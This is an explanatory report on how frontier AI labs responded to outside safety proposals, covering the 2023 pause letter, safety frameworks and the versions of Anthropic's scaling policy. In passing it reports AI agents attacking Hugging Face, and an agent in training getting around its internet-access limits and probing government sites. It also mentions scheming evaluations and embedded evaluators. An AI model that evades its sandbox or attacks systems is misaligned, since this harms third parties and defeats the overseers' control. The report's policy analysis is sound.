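# Outside AI safety proposals that frontier labs declined or weakened

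## Who makes the proposals, who decides, and what counts as weakened

Since 2023, campaigners, evaluators and academics outside the leading AI companies have asked those companies to pause training, let outside bodies block releases, cap computing power, and set danger thresholds that a company could not reinterpret once its model had reached them. The companies declined most of these requests or adopted looser versions. In autumn 2026, some of the companies began asking governments for rules similar to the ones they had refused.

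Frontier labs are the firms that train the most capable general AI models. The ones that come up most are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Each lab largely decides for itself what to train, how to test it and when to release it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some safety practices into legal duties, but most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary.

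Most of the proposals come from small non-profits, campaigns and research groups that work on the dangers of AI and have no authority over any lab. Eight of these groups come up repeatedly. Some need a lab's consent to do their work and others don't, which affects what they ask for and how forcefully they ask.

### Evaluators and campaigners

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the evaluator that appears most often. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, and it took its present name in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. Its staff measure what AI agents can do without human help and whether developers are on track to lose control of them. They need a lab to give them access to test its unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts extensive free access to their models.

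METR has never had the power to set the terms of its access. It did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. METR explained this in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* because it did not want people to think it had audited those models.

Things had improved by the time of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. But any company could leave the pilot until it approved its own non-public material for the report, and METR would not disclose that it had left. Companies could also redact non-public information about themselves. METR said that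 it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR deserves credit for publishing all of this. Still, an organisation in that position will think hard before asking a lab for something the lab is sure to strongly oppose.

Apollo Research, which began in London, tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that nobody gave them. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release and reports that it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose in its charter, citing fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). Some of that demand presumably comes from the labs, which would make them its customers while they also control its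 access to their models. By September 2026 Apollo Research was calling for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to that of its own staff. Only the lab can grant that access, unless a government orders it.

Campaigners can make proposals without anyone's consent. The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon among the signatories, which suggests how varied they were.

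ControlAI bypasses the labs and lobbies legislators. Its head, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. It also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK parliament as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law News noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Miotti gave evidence in the same series of Canadian parliamentary hearings as Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that worked for two decades on the theory of making advanced AI safe and now argues for an international halt.

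PauseAI is a volunteer movement that protests outside lab offices and lobbies for a treaty. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does both research and advocacy. It wrote the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. SaferAI, a French non-profit that fits neither type well, grades the safety policies that labs publish, so it needs only public documents from them.

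Evaluators who want continued access to a lab tend to ask for things it might grant, while campaigners can ask for a global ban and lose nothing if a lab ignores them. A simple count of refusals would therefore make evaluators look more persuasive than they are.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Much of the argument between these groups and the labs concerns safety frameworks, which are labs' published policies on how they will judge and handle severe risks from their models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions from twelve developers and describes their common elements: capability thresholds, evaluations to determine whether a model has crossed one, and a consequence if it has.

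A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework calls for a response. The threshold and response together form an if-then commitment, meaning that if the model shows the ability, specified safeguards must be in place before work continues. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes an example from OpenAI. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI then commits not to deploy the model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has done so.

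METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the second international AI summit, held in Seoul.

At that summit, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Microsoft, Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and say what the company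 would do if a model met those thresholds. If the company could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve developers had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The commitments contain no penalty for a signatory that publishes nothing.

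The Seoul summit led to at most nine of the twelve frameworks, since three existed before it opened, and some of those nine developers might have written one anyway. But it turned a practice of three labs into something a large AI company had to explain not doing. The frameworks have since gained some legal force under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law that requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

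### Trigger, judge, consequence, exit

A proposal to bind a lab has four parts, stated or implied: a trigger that sets it off, a judge who decides whether the trigger has occurred, a consequence that must then follow, and an exit that lets the lab withdraw. A lab has declined a proposal if it adopted no part of it, and weakened it if it adopted the proposal but loosened any of these four parts.

An invented proposal might read: *If a model passes test T, outside body B halts its release until safeguard S exists.* Suppose T is a set of 100 laboratory-planning tasks with a pass mark of 60, B is a non-profit to which the lab has signed away power over releases, and S is a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests in B's own trials. A new model scores 63. Under this proposal, B stops the release, the lab builds the filter, B tests it, and the model goes on sale when the filter works. The pass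 mark is a tripwire, a threshold that the parties fix in advance and that triggers a fixed action when crossed, with no further judgement by the lab.

Suppose the lab agrees to everything except the number, so B will halt the release if "the overall evidence, including T" points to a serious rise in risk. The 63 is then one piece of evidence among several. The lab can also cite a study in which novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine, and B has to argue the point as the launch date approaches.

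In another version of the case, the number is restored but the lab's own safety committee marks the test. The committee finds that four of the tasks had leaked into the model's training data and counts them as failures, which lowers the score to 59, and the release goes ahead. The committee may well be right about the leak. But it looked for errors after seeing a score that would cost the lab money, and it probably would not have checked a score of 57 as closely.

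Even if B decides again, the lab can weaken the proposal by softening the consequence of a pass. Suppose a pass now requires the lab only to publish a risk report and give B thirty days' notice. B rules that 63 is a pass, the lab publishes the report, and a month later it sells the model without a filter. A less obvious way to soften the consequence is to keep the word "halt" but apply it only to public release. The lab's own staff then keep using the model, so the halt doesn't help if the danger is that someone steals the model or that the lab loses control of it.

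The exit is easy to overlook because the original proposal has none. A competitor clause adds one in a single sentence, which lets the lab proceed if a rival has released a comparable model without S. The trigger, judge and consequence stay the same, but B's halt now lasts only until the first rival releases such a model. The right to amend the policy is a simpler exit, since a lab that can raise the pass mark to 70 in the week after the result doesn't need a competitor clause. METR found provisions for updating in all twelve frameworks.

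The four parts probably do not matter equally. A vague trigger can still bind a lab if an independent judge applies it, as courts do with words like "reasonable", while an exact trigger that the lab assesses itself binds about as much as the lab wants it to. "Weakened" describes a change without implying that the change was wrong, since Test T might be a bad test. A rigid rule built on a poor test would stop harmless models and allow dangerous ones. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, argues that qualitative thresholds leave "important flexibility" while the science of assessing these risks is young.

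The Seoul commitments are stronger on some of the four parts than on others. The consequence is severe, since it extends to not developing a model at all. Each company sets its own threshold as the trigger, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. The company is also the judge, and continues only if it assesses that the remaining risk is below its threshold. The exit is loose, since the signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve", though they promised to explain any changes publicly.

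### What outsiders cannot see

Private requests leave no public trace. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that covers the organisation's lab relationships and policy work as well as the models it tests. Staff may remark that a lab's framework lacks a component that METR recommends. They may not comment on a lab from non-public information, and the policy warns that even confirming a lack of access to something can give information away. So if someone at METR asked a lab for a stricter threshold, nobody outside would know whether the lab refused or agreed. If it agreed, the threshold would appear in the next version of the framework as the lab's own idea. Hidden refusals make the labs look more open than they are, hidden acceptances make the outside groups look weaker than they are, and public documents give no way to tell which effect is larger. The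 2026 pilot has the same problem, because four companies appear in the report but a fifth could have started and withdrawn.

It is also often unclear whose idea a proposal was. METR prototyped the approach of tying safeguards to measured abilities and Anthropic published the first policy of the kind, so each has a fair claim to it. Holden Karnofsky, whom Zhu cites for setting out if-then commitments, was outside the labs when he did so and later joined Anthropic. Outside groups and labs also both contribute to documents that look neutral. People from SaferAI and Apollo Research helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among its industry reviewers.

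Even the published frameworks are hard to use as evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the same twelve developers, found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them. Zhu estimates that labs' own accounts of their revisions omit or only vaguely mention 64% of the material changes between versions, and omit 30% entirely. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements.

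A lab that drops a promise will usually give a reason, for instance that the evidence is immature or that rivals would not follow. The lab may believe this, or it may want to avoid delaying a release, and its public explanation would be the same either way. To tell these motives apart, it can help to check whether the change came just before a release that the old wording would have delayed, and whether the lab accepted another request to which the same objection applied.

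## The request to pause, from the 2023 open letter to the delays of late 2026

Outsiders' simplest request to the labs is to stop for a while. A lab can stop alone (a unilateral pause), it can promise to stop if the others do (a conditional pause), or a government can order all of them to stop (a mandated pause). The difference matters because the labs' main objection is that rivals would gain, and rivals gain only from a pause they don't join.

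### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and reached the press a week later. Its signatories called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

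Research on existing systems could continue during the pause. The labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. They agreed with OpenAI's recent statement that labs might "at some point" need independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come.

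The open letter lacked much of what a lab would have needed to sign it. It did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested total training computation as a proxy but gave no number. The letter named no judge, and it required a verifiable pause without saying how to verify it. It set a minimum length for the pause but no condition for ending it. The institute conceded that the coordination it wanted would take longer than six months, and hoped the pause would help build the political will for it.

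The institute cited the precedent of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison is useful but too favorable to the proposal, because most of those biologists worked in universities and had no competing products to sell.

Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed too, as did three researchers at DeepMind, according to the news site The Decoder. The number of signatories later reached 31,810. Some early signatures were fake because people shared the letter before its embargo ended and others added names that the institute hadn't yet checked.

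Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign for the opposite reason to the labs. He wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. He was worried about AI smarter than humans, and he thought a lab might cross the critical line without noticing.

### What the labs answered, and what they did

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, responded to the letter within days on the *Hard Fork* podcast. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* that the hosts asked why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to stop. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied. He saw no effective way to pause without governments.

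Pichai's objection is a good one against a unilateral pause, but the letter proposed a joint pause, with a government moratorium as the fallback. He supported regulation and called the spirit of the letter good, so he and the signatories agreed on more than the headlines suggested. However, he didn't ask any government for a moratorium, which would have removed his objection.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). His criticism was fair, since the letter's trigger was vague. The following month, he and other lab leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. That statement did not ask companies to do anything in particular, and Fortune (2023) remarked that its 22 words hardly contained more nuance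 than the letter.

For a while OpenAI may have been doing roughly what the letter asked. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) covers Altman's remarks that spring. In April he said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't "for some time". On 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that it had no plans to start within six months, a period that ran past the end of the letter's minimum pause. Google, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI, still carried on with Gemini and expected it to be its most powerful system yet.

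Altman's remarks still fell far short of a pause. He said OpenAI was waiting because it was not ready, which suggests that the company gave up little by waiting. OpenAI kept adding abilities to GPT-4, and Altman said this work raised safety issues that the letter had left out. Nobody outside the company could check what it was training. In February, Morgan Stanley analysts had claimed, based on chip sales figures, that GPT-5 was already under way.

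Elsewhere, investment and the number of competitors grew during the six months. Gizmodo (2023) noted that by October Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, Meta was reportedly preparing a model to match OpenAI's best, and OpenAI had added speech and image recognition to ChatGPT. Musk had founded xAI about four months after signing the letter.

In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), executive director Anthony Aguirre complained that the companies admitted a pause might be necessary but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they would slow down. The institute cited US Senate hearings and a tougher draft of the EU's AI law as progress, but Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, noted that no new laws had passed.

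The institute's president, Max Tegmark, gave a different account of the aim. *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) quotes him saying that he never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing one. That is easy to say after the pause failed to happen, but it fits the letter. The letter's lack of a trigger or a judge makes more sense if it was meant to start an argument than if it was meant for companies to sign. Either way, the labs declined the pause, since none of them adopted any part of it as a commitment.

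### From a deadline to a condition

In September 2025 two protesters went on hunger strike to make a much smaller request. Guido Reichstadter began his strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and a few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his outside Google DeepMind in London. Dazed (2025) reported that Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, in an open letter to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. The San Francisco Standard (2025) described Reichstadter's demand to Anthropic in the same terms, though accounts differ on whether his was conditional. Anthropic had not publicly responded by mid-September.

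Trazzi had designed his demand around Pichai's objection. The promise would not have put DeepMind behind its competitors, because DeepMind would have had to pause only once all of them had stopped. But the companies were very unlikely to stop together unless governments made them, so the promise would have done little on its own. Its value would have been as a signal. If several lab heads had agreed, a government considering a mandated pause would have known that the industry was prepared to accept one. Lab heads who refused would have had to give a reason other than competition.

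A month later the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* instead called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement on safety. It dropped the 2023 letter's six-month period and its use of GPT-4 as the reference point. The ban would have left every product then on the market alone while forbidding what several labs described as their goal. By late 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures on the institute's site, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter.

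The statement also shifted the request towards legislators, since a company can't impose a ban on its rivals. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules existed.

Anthropic came closest to answering the hunger strikers in June 2026, nine months after the strikes. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, it pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger called this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse. That prediction is fair, but it could apply to any conditional pause, including the one Trazzi went on hunger strike for.

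Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis, Altman and Musk all supported the plan that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published that September. But Amodei had written that his plan did not mean halting training, so their support did not answer Trazzi's question.

### The argument against stopping alone

The labs' main argument is that if a careful lab stops by itself, a less careful one will take the lead and build the dangerous model anyway. The strength of this argument depends on how long the pause lasts compared with the lab's lead.

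Suppose lab A is two months ahead of lab B, both move at the same speed, and A is more careful. Some dangerous ability, X, is six months away for A, so it is eight months away for B. The table shows when each lab reaches X, counting from today.

| What the labs do | A reaches X | B reaches X | Who gets there first | Delay before anyone has X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stops | month 6 | month 8 | A | none |
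| A alone stops for six weeks | month 7.5 | month 8 | A | six weeks |
| A alone stops for six months | month 12 | month 8 | B | two months |
| Both stop for six months | month 12 | month 14 | A | six months |
| Both promise six months, but B secretly continues | month 12 | month 8 | B | two months |

If one lab pauses alone, it delays X by the length of the pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. If A has a two-month lead, a six-month pause delays X by two months and leaves A four months behind the rival it was worried about. The argument against pausing alone would therefore have been strong if one lab had attempted the six months that the 2023 signatories proposed. It is weak against a six-week pause, because A would still reach X first and would have six more weeks to make its model safe.

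The case assumes that B's speed is independent of A's, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that a lab which is ahead also accelerates the field. If B partly follows A's results, or raises money by pointing to A, a pause at A also slows B and gains more time than the table shows. The case also omits two risks of pausing. A could lose staff and customers during a long pause, and if each model speeds up work on the next, B's four-month lead may be much harder to close than A's two-month lead was.

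Pausing would also reduce a lab's influence. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top": it adopts good safety practices and uses competition for staff and customers to push rivals into copying them. He thinks this works best if Anthropic is at the front of the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy itself, arguing that by racing to superintelligence Anthropic induces others to race there too, towards a standard of safety that he considers "woefully inadequate".

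The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that A is the careful one. Every lab can claim to be A. If they all do, they all keep going for the same reason, even though at most one can be right.

Real leads seem to be about this size. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Anthropic delayed the release but did not halt training, so it could keep working on successors. Even after the delay, Anthropic was one of the two companies that Alberto thought in September others would struggle to catch.

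### Why a joint pause needs verification

In the fourth row of the table, where both labs stop, the competitive argument no longer applies. A keeps its two-month lead, and the world gets the full six months. The Future of Life Institute gave this reply in 2023, when it wrote that the labs might want a pause but feel too much competitive pressure to take one, and that a public commitment from all of them would ease that pressure.

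The last row shows that if B secretly keeps training during a joint pause, the result is the same as if A had paused alone. A doesn't need perfect information to be safe, because it can restart while it's still level or ahead if it finds out within two months that B is still training. So A has to detect cheating before its lead runs out, which is demanding when leads are short but doesn't sound impossible.

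In 2023 Tegmark suggested monitoring hardware, since few companies make the chips and the largest computing centres use so much power that they are visible from space. This would help to find secret sites, but the leading labs' sites are mostly known, and monitoring hardware is much less useful for telling whether a known site is training a new model or answering customers' questions. That requires someone inside the lab. Amodei reached the same conclusion in September 2026, when he called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

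Even labs willing to pause face two more obstacles, legal limits on coordination and competition from China. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The institute argued in 2023 that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which may have been true then but does not apply to a longer pause. Tegmark thought the Chinese Communist Party had its own reasons to stop a Chinese company from building something that could overthrow the Party. Amodei thinks democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones but take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

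Competition can't explain every refusal. In November 2026 Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. If every lab in every country paused together, only the first reason would no longer apply. Someone who accepts the other two would turn down even a verified joint pause, unless the safety gained from the extra time outweighed the benefits lost to the delay. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

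### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026 employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They had leverage that the signatories of the 2023 letter mostly lacked, because they do the work that a slowdown would affect and can resign. Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which he published on 12 September with a link to the staff letter.

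He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he believed this had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that summer. He feared that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

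His plan has three steps. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones. He defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He set no date or length for a slowdown, though he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

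Amodei also explained why he had not supported the 2023 letter. A pause made "little sense" then, he wrote, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about technical research but a poor answer to the rest of the letter, whose signatories wanted to use the time to set up shared safety protocols and independent outside auditors. In 2026 Amodei was asking for common safety standards and independent evaluators. Labs and governments could have begun building those with weak models, and more easily, since less money was at stake.

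Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development, as Alberto reports.

### The halts of 2026 and who could end them

By then OpenAI had already halted some training on its own. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, namely the part that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused all other training,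 testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that the company would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Both times, OpenAI paused alone as a leading lab in the middle of a race, which the argument against unilateral pauses would seem to rule out. The August pause was short enough to fit inside a lead of a month or two. The September pause had no fixed length, so OpenAI couldn't have known how much time it would lose. In both cases OpenAI chose when to stop, how much to stop and how much improvement it needed to restart.

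Anthropic announced the next delay on 30 November, 11 days after it listed its shares on the Nasdaq. In his second essay, published that day, Amodei outlined US legislation and wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its general abilities from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January because Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) than it then had. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

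During the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was in the process of moving more than 100 other employees. It also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models onto isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

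Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside would know that a pause happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining begins, and Anthropic decides when the security work is good enough. The post offers some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal trouble. Anthropic also warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Its share price rose about 7% on the morning after the essay, but an index was adding the stock that day and funds had to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

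A lone pause of about six weeks also does a leading lab the least harm, as in the second row of the table, so the delay can't show whether Anthropic would accept a pause long enough to lose the lead. The delay may still have been sincere, and Anthropic may have got six weeks of valuable security work while keeping its place.

The waiting periods in the same essay deal with recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor and suggests that Anthropic may lengthen it over time. He wants the law to require a longer wait, initially about 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend considerably.

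The voluntary 14-day wait is short enough to work around, but a legal wait of 60 or 90 days probably isn't. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished a frontier model every 48 days, a 14-day wait would keep researchers from using their newest model for less than a third of each cycle, and they could use the previous one in the meantime. Under a 60-day wait, no model could help build its immediate successor, because the successor would be finished before the wait ended. Under a 90-day wait, a model would become available only six days before the lab finished the second model after it. These numbers are rough because real training runs overlap and finish at irregular intervals.

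Even the longer wait has critics. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, were doubtful about approving models one at a time, because nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. They feared that companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

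Amodei's last principle comes closest to a mandated pause. He would have a regulator set capability levels beyond which companies could not train or deploy models without adequate safety measures. He preferred this to a limit on computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal for limits a few hours after the essay, but didn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

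If Congress passed Amodei's version, a body outside the labs would decide when a halt started and ended. The labs made both decisions themselves in every halt they carried out in 2026.

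## Anthropic's promise to stop if safeguards fell behind, 2023 to 2026

For more than two years, Anthropic had something close to a standing promise to unilaterally pause the training and release of its models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with their capabilities. The idea came largely from outside the company. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, had helped develop the original idea.

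### The outside proposal and the first policy

In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky worked with ARC Evals (now METR) on what they called responsible scaling policies, as he recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). A company with such a policy would make if-then commitments, under which a model with a certain dangerous ability would require certain safeguards. The company would test rigorously for those abilities and prioritize the safeguards, so that a positive result wouldn't catch it unprepared. Karnofsky hoped that fear of embarrassment would make companies finish their safeguards on time, and that regulators would later copy the practices that worked. He writes that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal.

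ARC Evals also suggested an exception, because it feared that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. A company could reserve the right to continue if it believed that other developers posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. This requirement would probably discourage companies from using the clause, since they would have to announce that their own models posed an immediate danger of catastrophe.

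Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis on the blog of the policy research group GovAI, describes the commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

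The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the first version also set specific rules for testing. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, or every three months. It would design the tests to give warning while a model still needed about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model that passed one test could have grown at most fourfold in effective compute by the next, so it would still be short of the dangerous level.

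Outside critics thought the policy was too weak. Some pointed out that Anthropic could rewrite it at any time, so a pause would depend on whether the company's leaders still wanted one when the moment came. Some doubted that tests would detect a dangerous ability early enough, and defenders of the policy replied that the sixfold buffer was meant to address this. Other critics thought that safety advocates should be asking governments to slow AI down directly, for example by limiting the computing power in a training run, and that work on conditional promises would take effort away from this.

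The doubts about testing turned out to be well founded. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, included in its log of policy updates (2026), Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer and had no technique for predicting such buffers with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it relaxed the rules on the buffer and the timing.

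### The wording in four versions

The table applies the four-part test to the versions that matter most. Anthropic could also revise every one of them.

| | 1.0 (September 2023) | 2.0 (October 2024) | 2.2 (May 2025) | 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches the next level on tests fixed in advance | Anthropic can't show that a model is far enough from a threshold | As in 2.0, with more thresholds | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will |
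| Judge | Anthropic, with its board approving the tests | Anthropic, with some outside expert input | As in 2.0 | Anthropic |
| Consequence | Pause development and deployment until safeguards are ready | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | As in 2.0, but the required security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
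| Exit | An "extreme emergency" | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | As in 2.0 | Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead |

Anthropic remained the judge in every version of its policy, but the conditions under which it could loosen its restrictions broadened early. Version 1.0 allowed this if, for instance, "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund note that from the second version, Anthropic needed only to find that another developer would pass one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Ordinary carelessness by a rival was therefore enough. Anthropic said that in that case it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

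The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A footnote contained an exception, so someone who read only the summary would reasonably have thought that the promise was unconditional.

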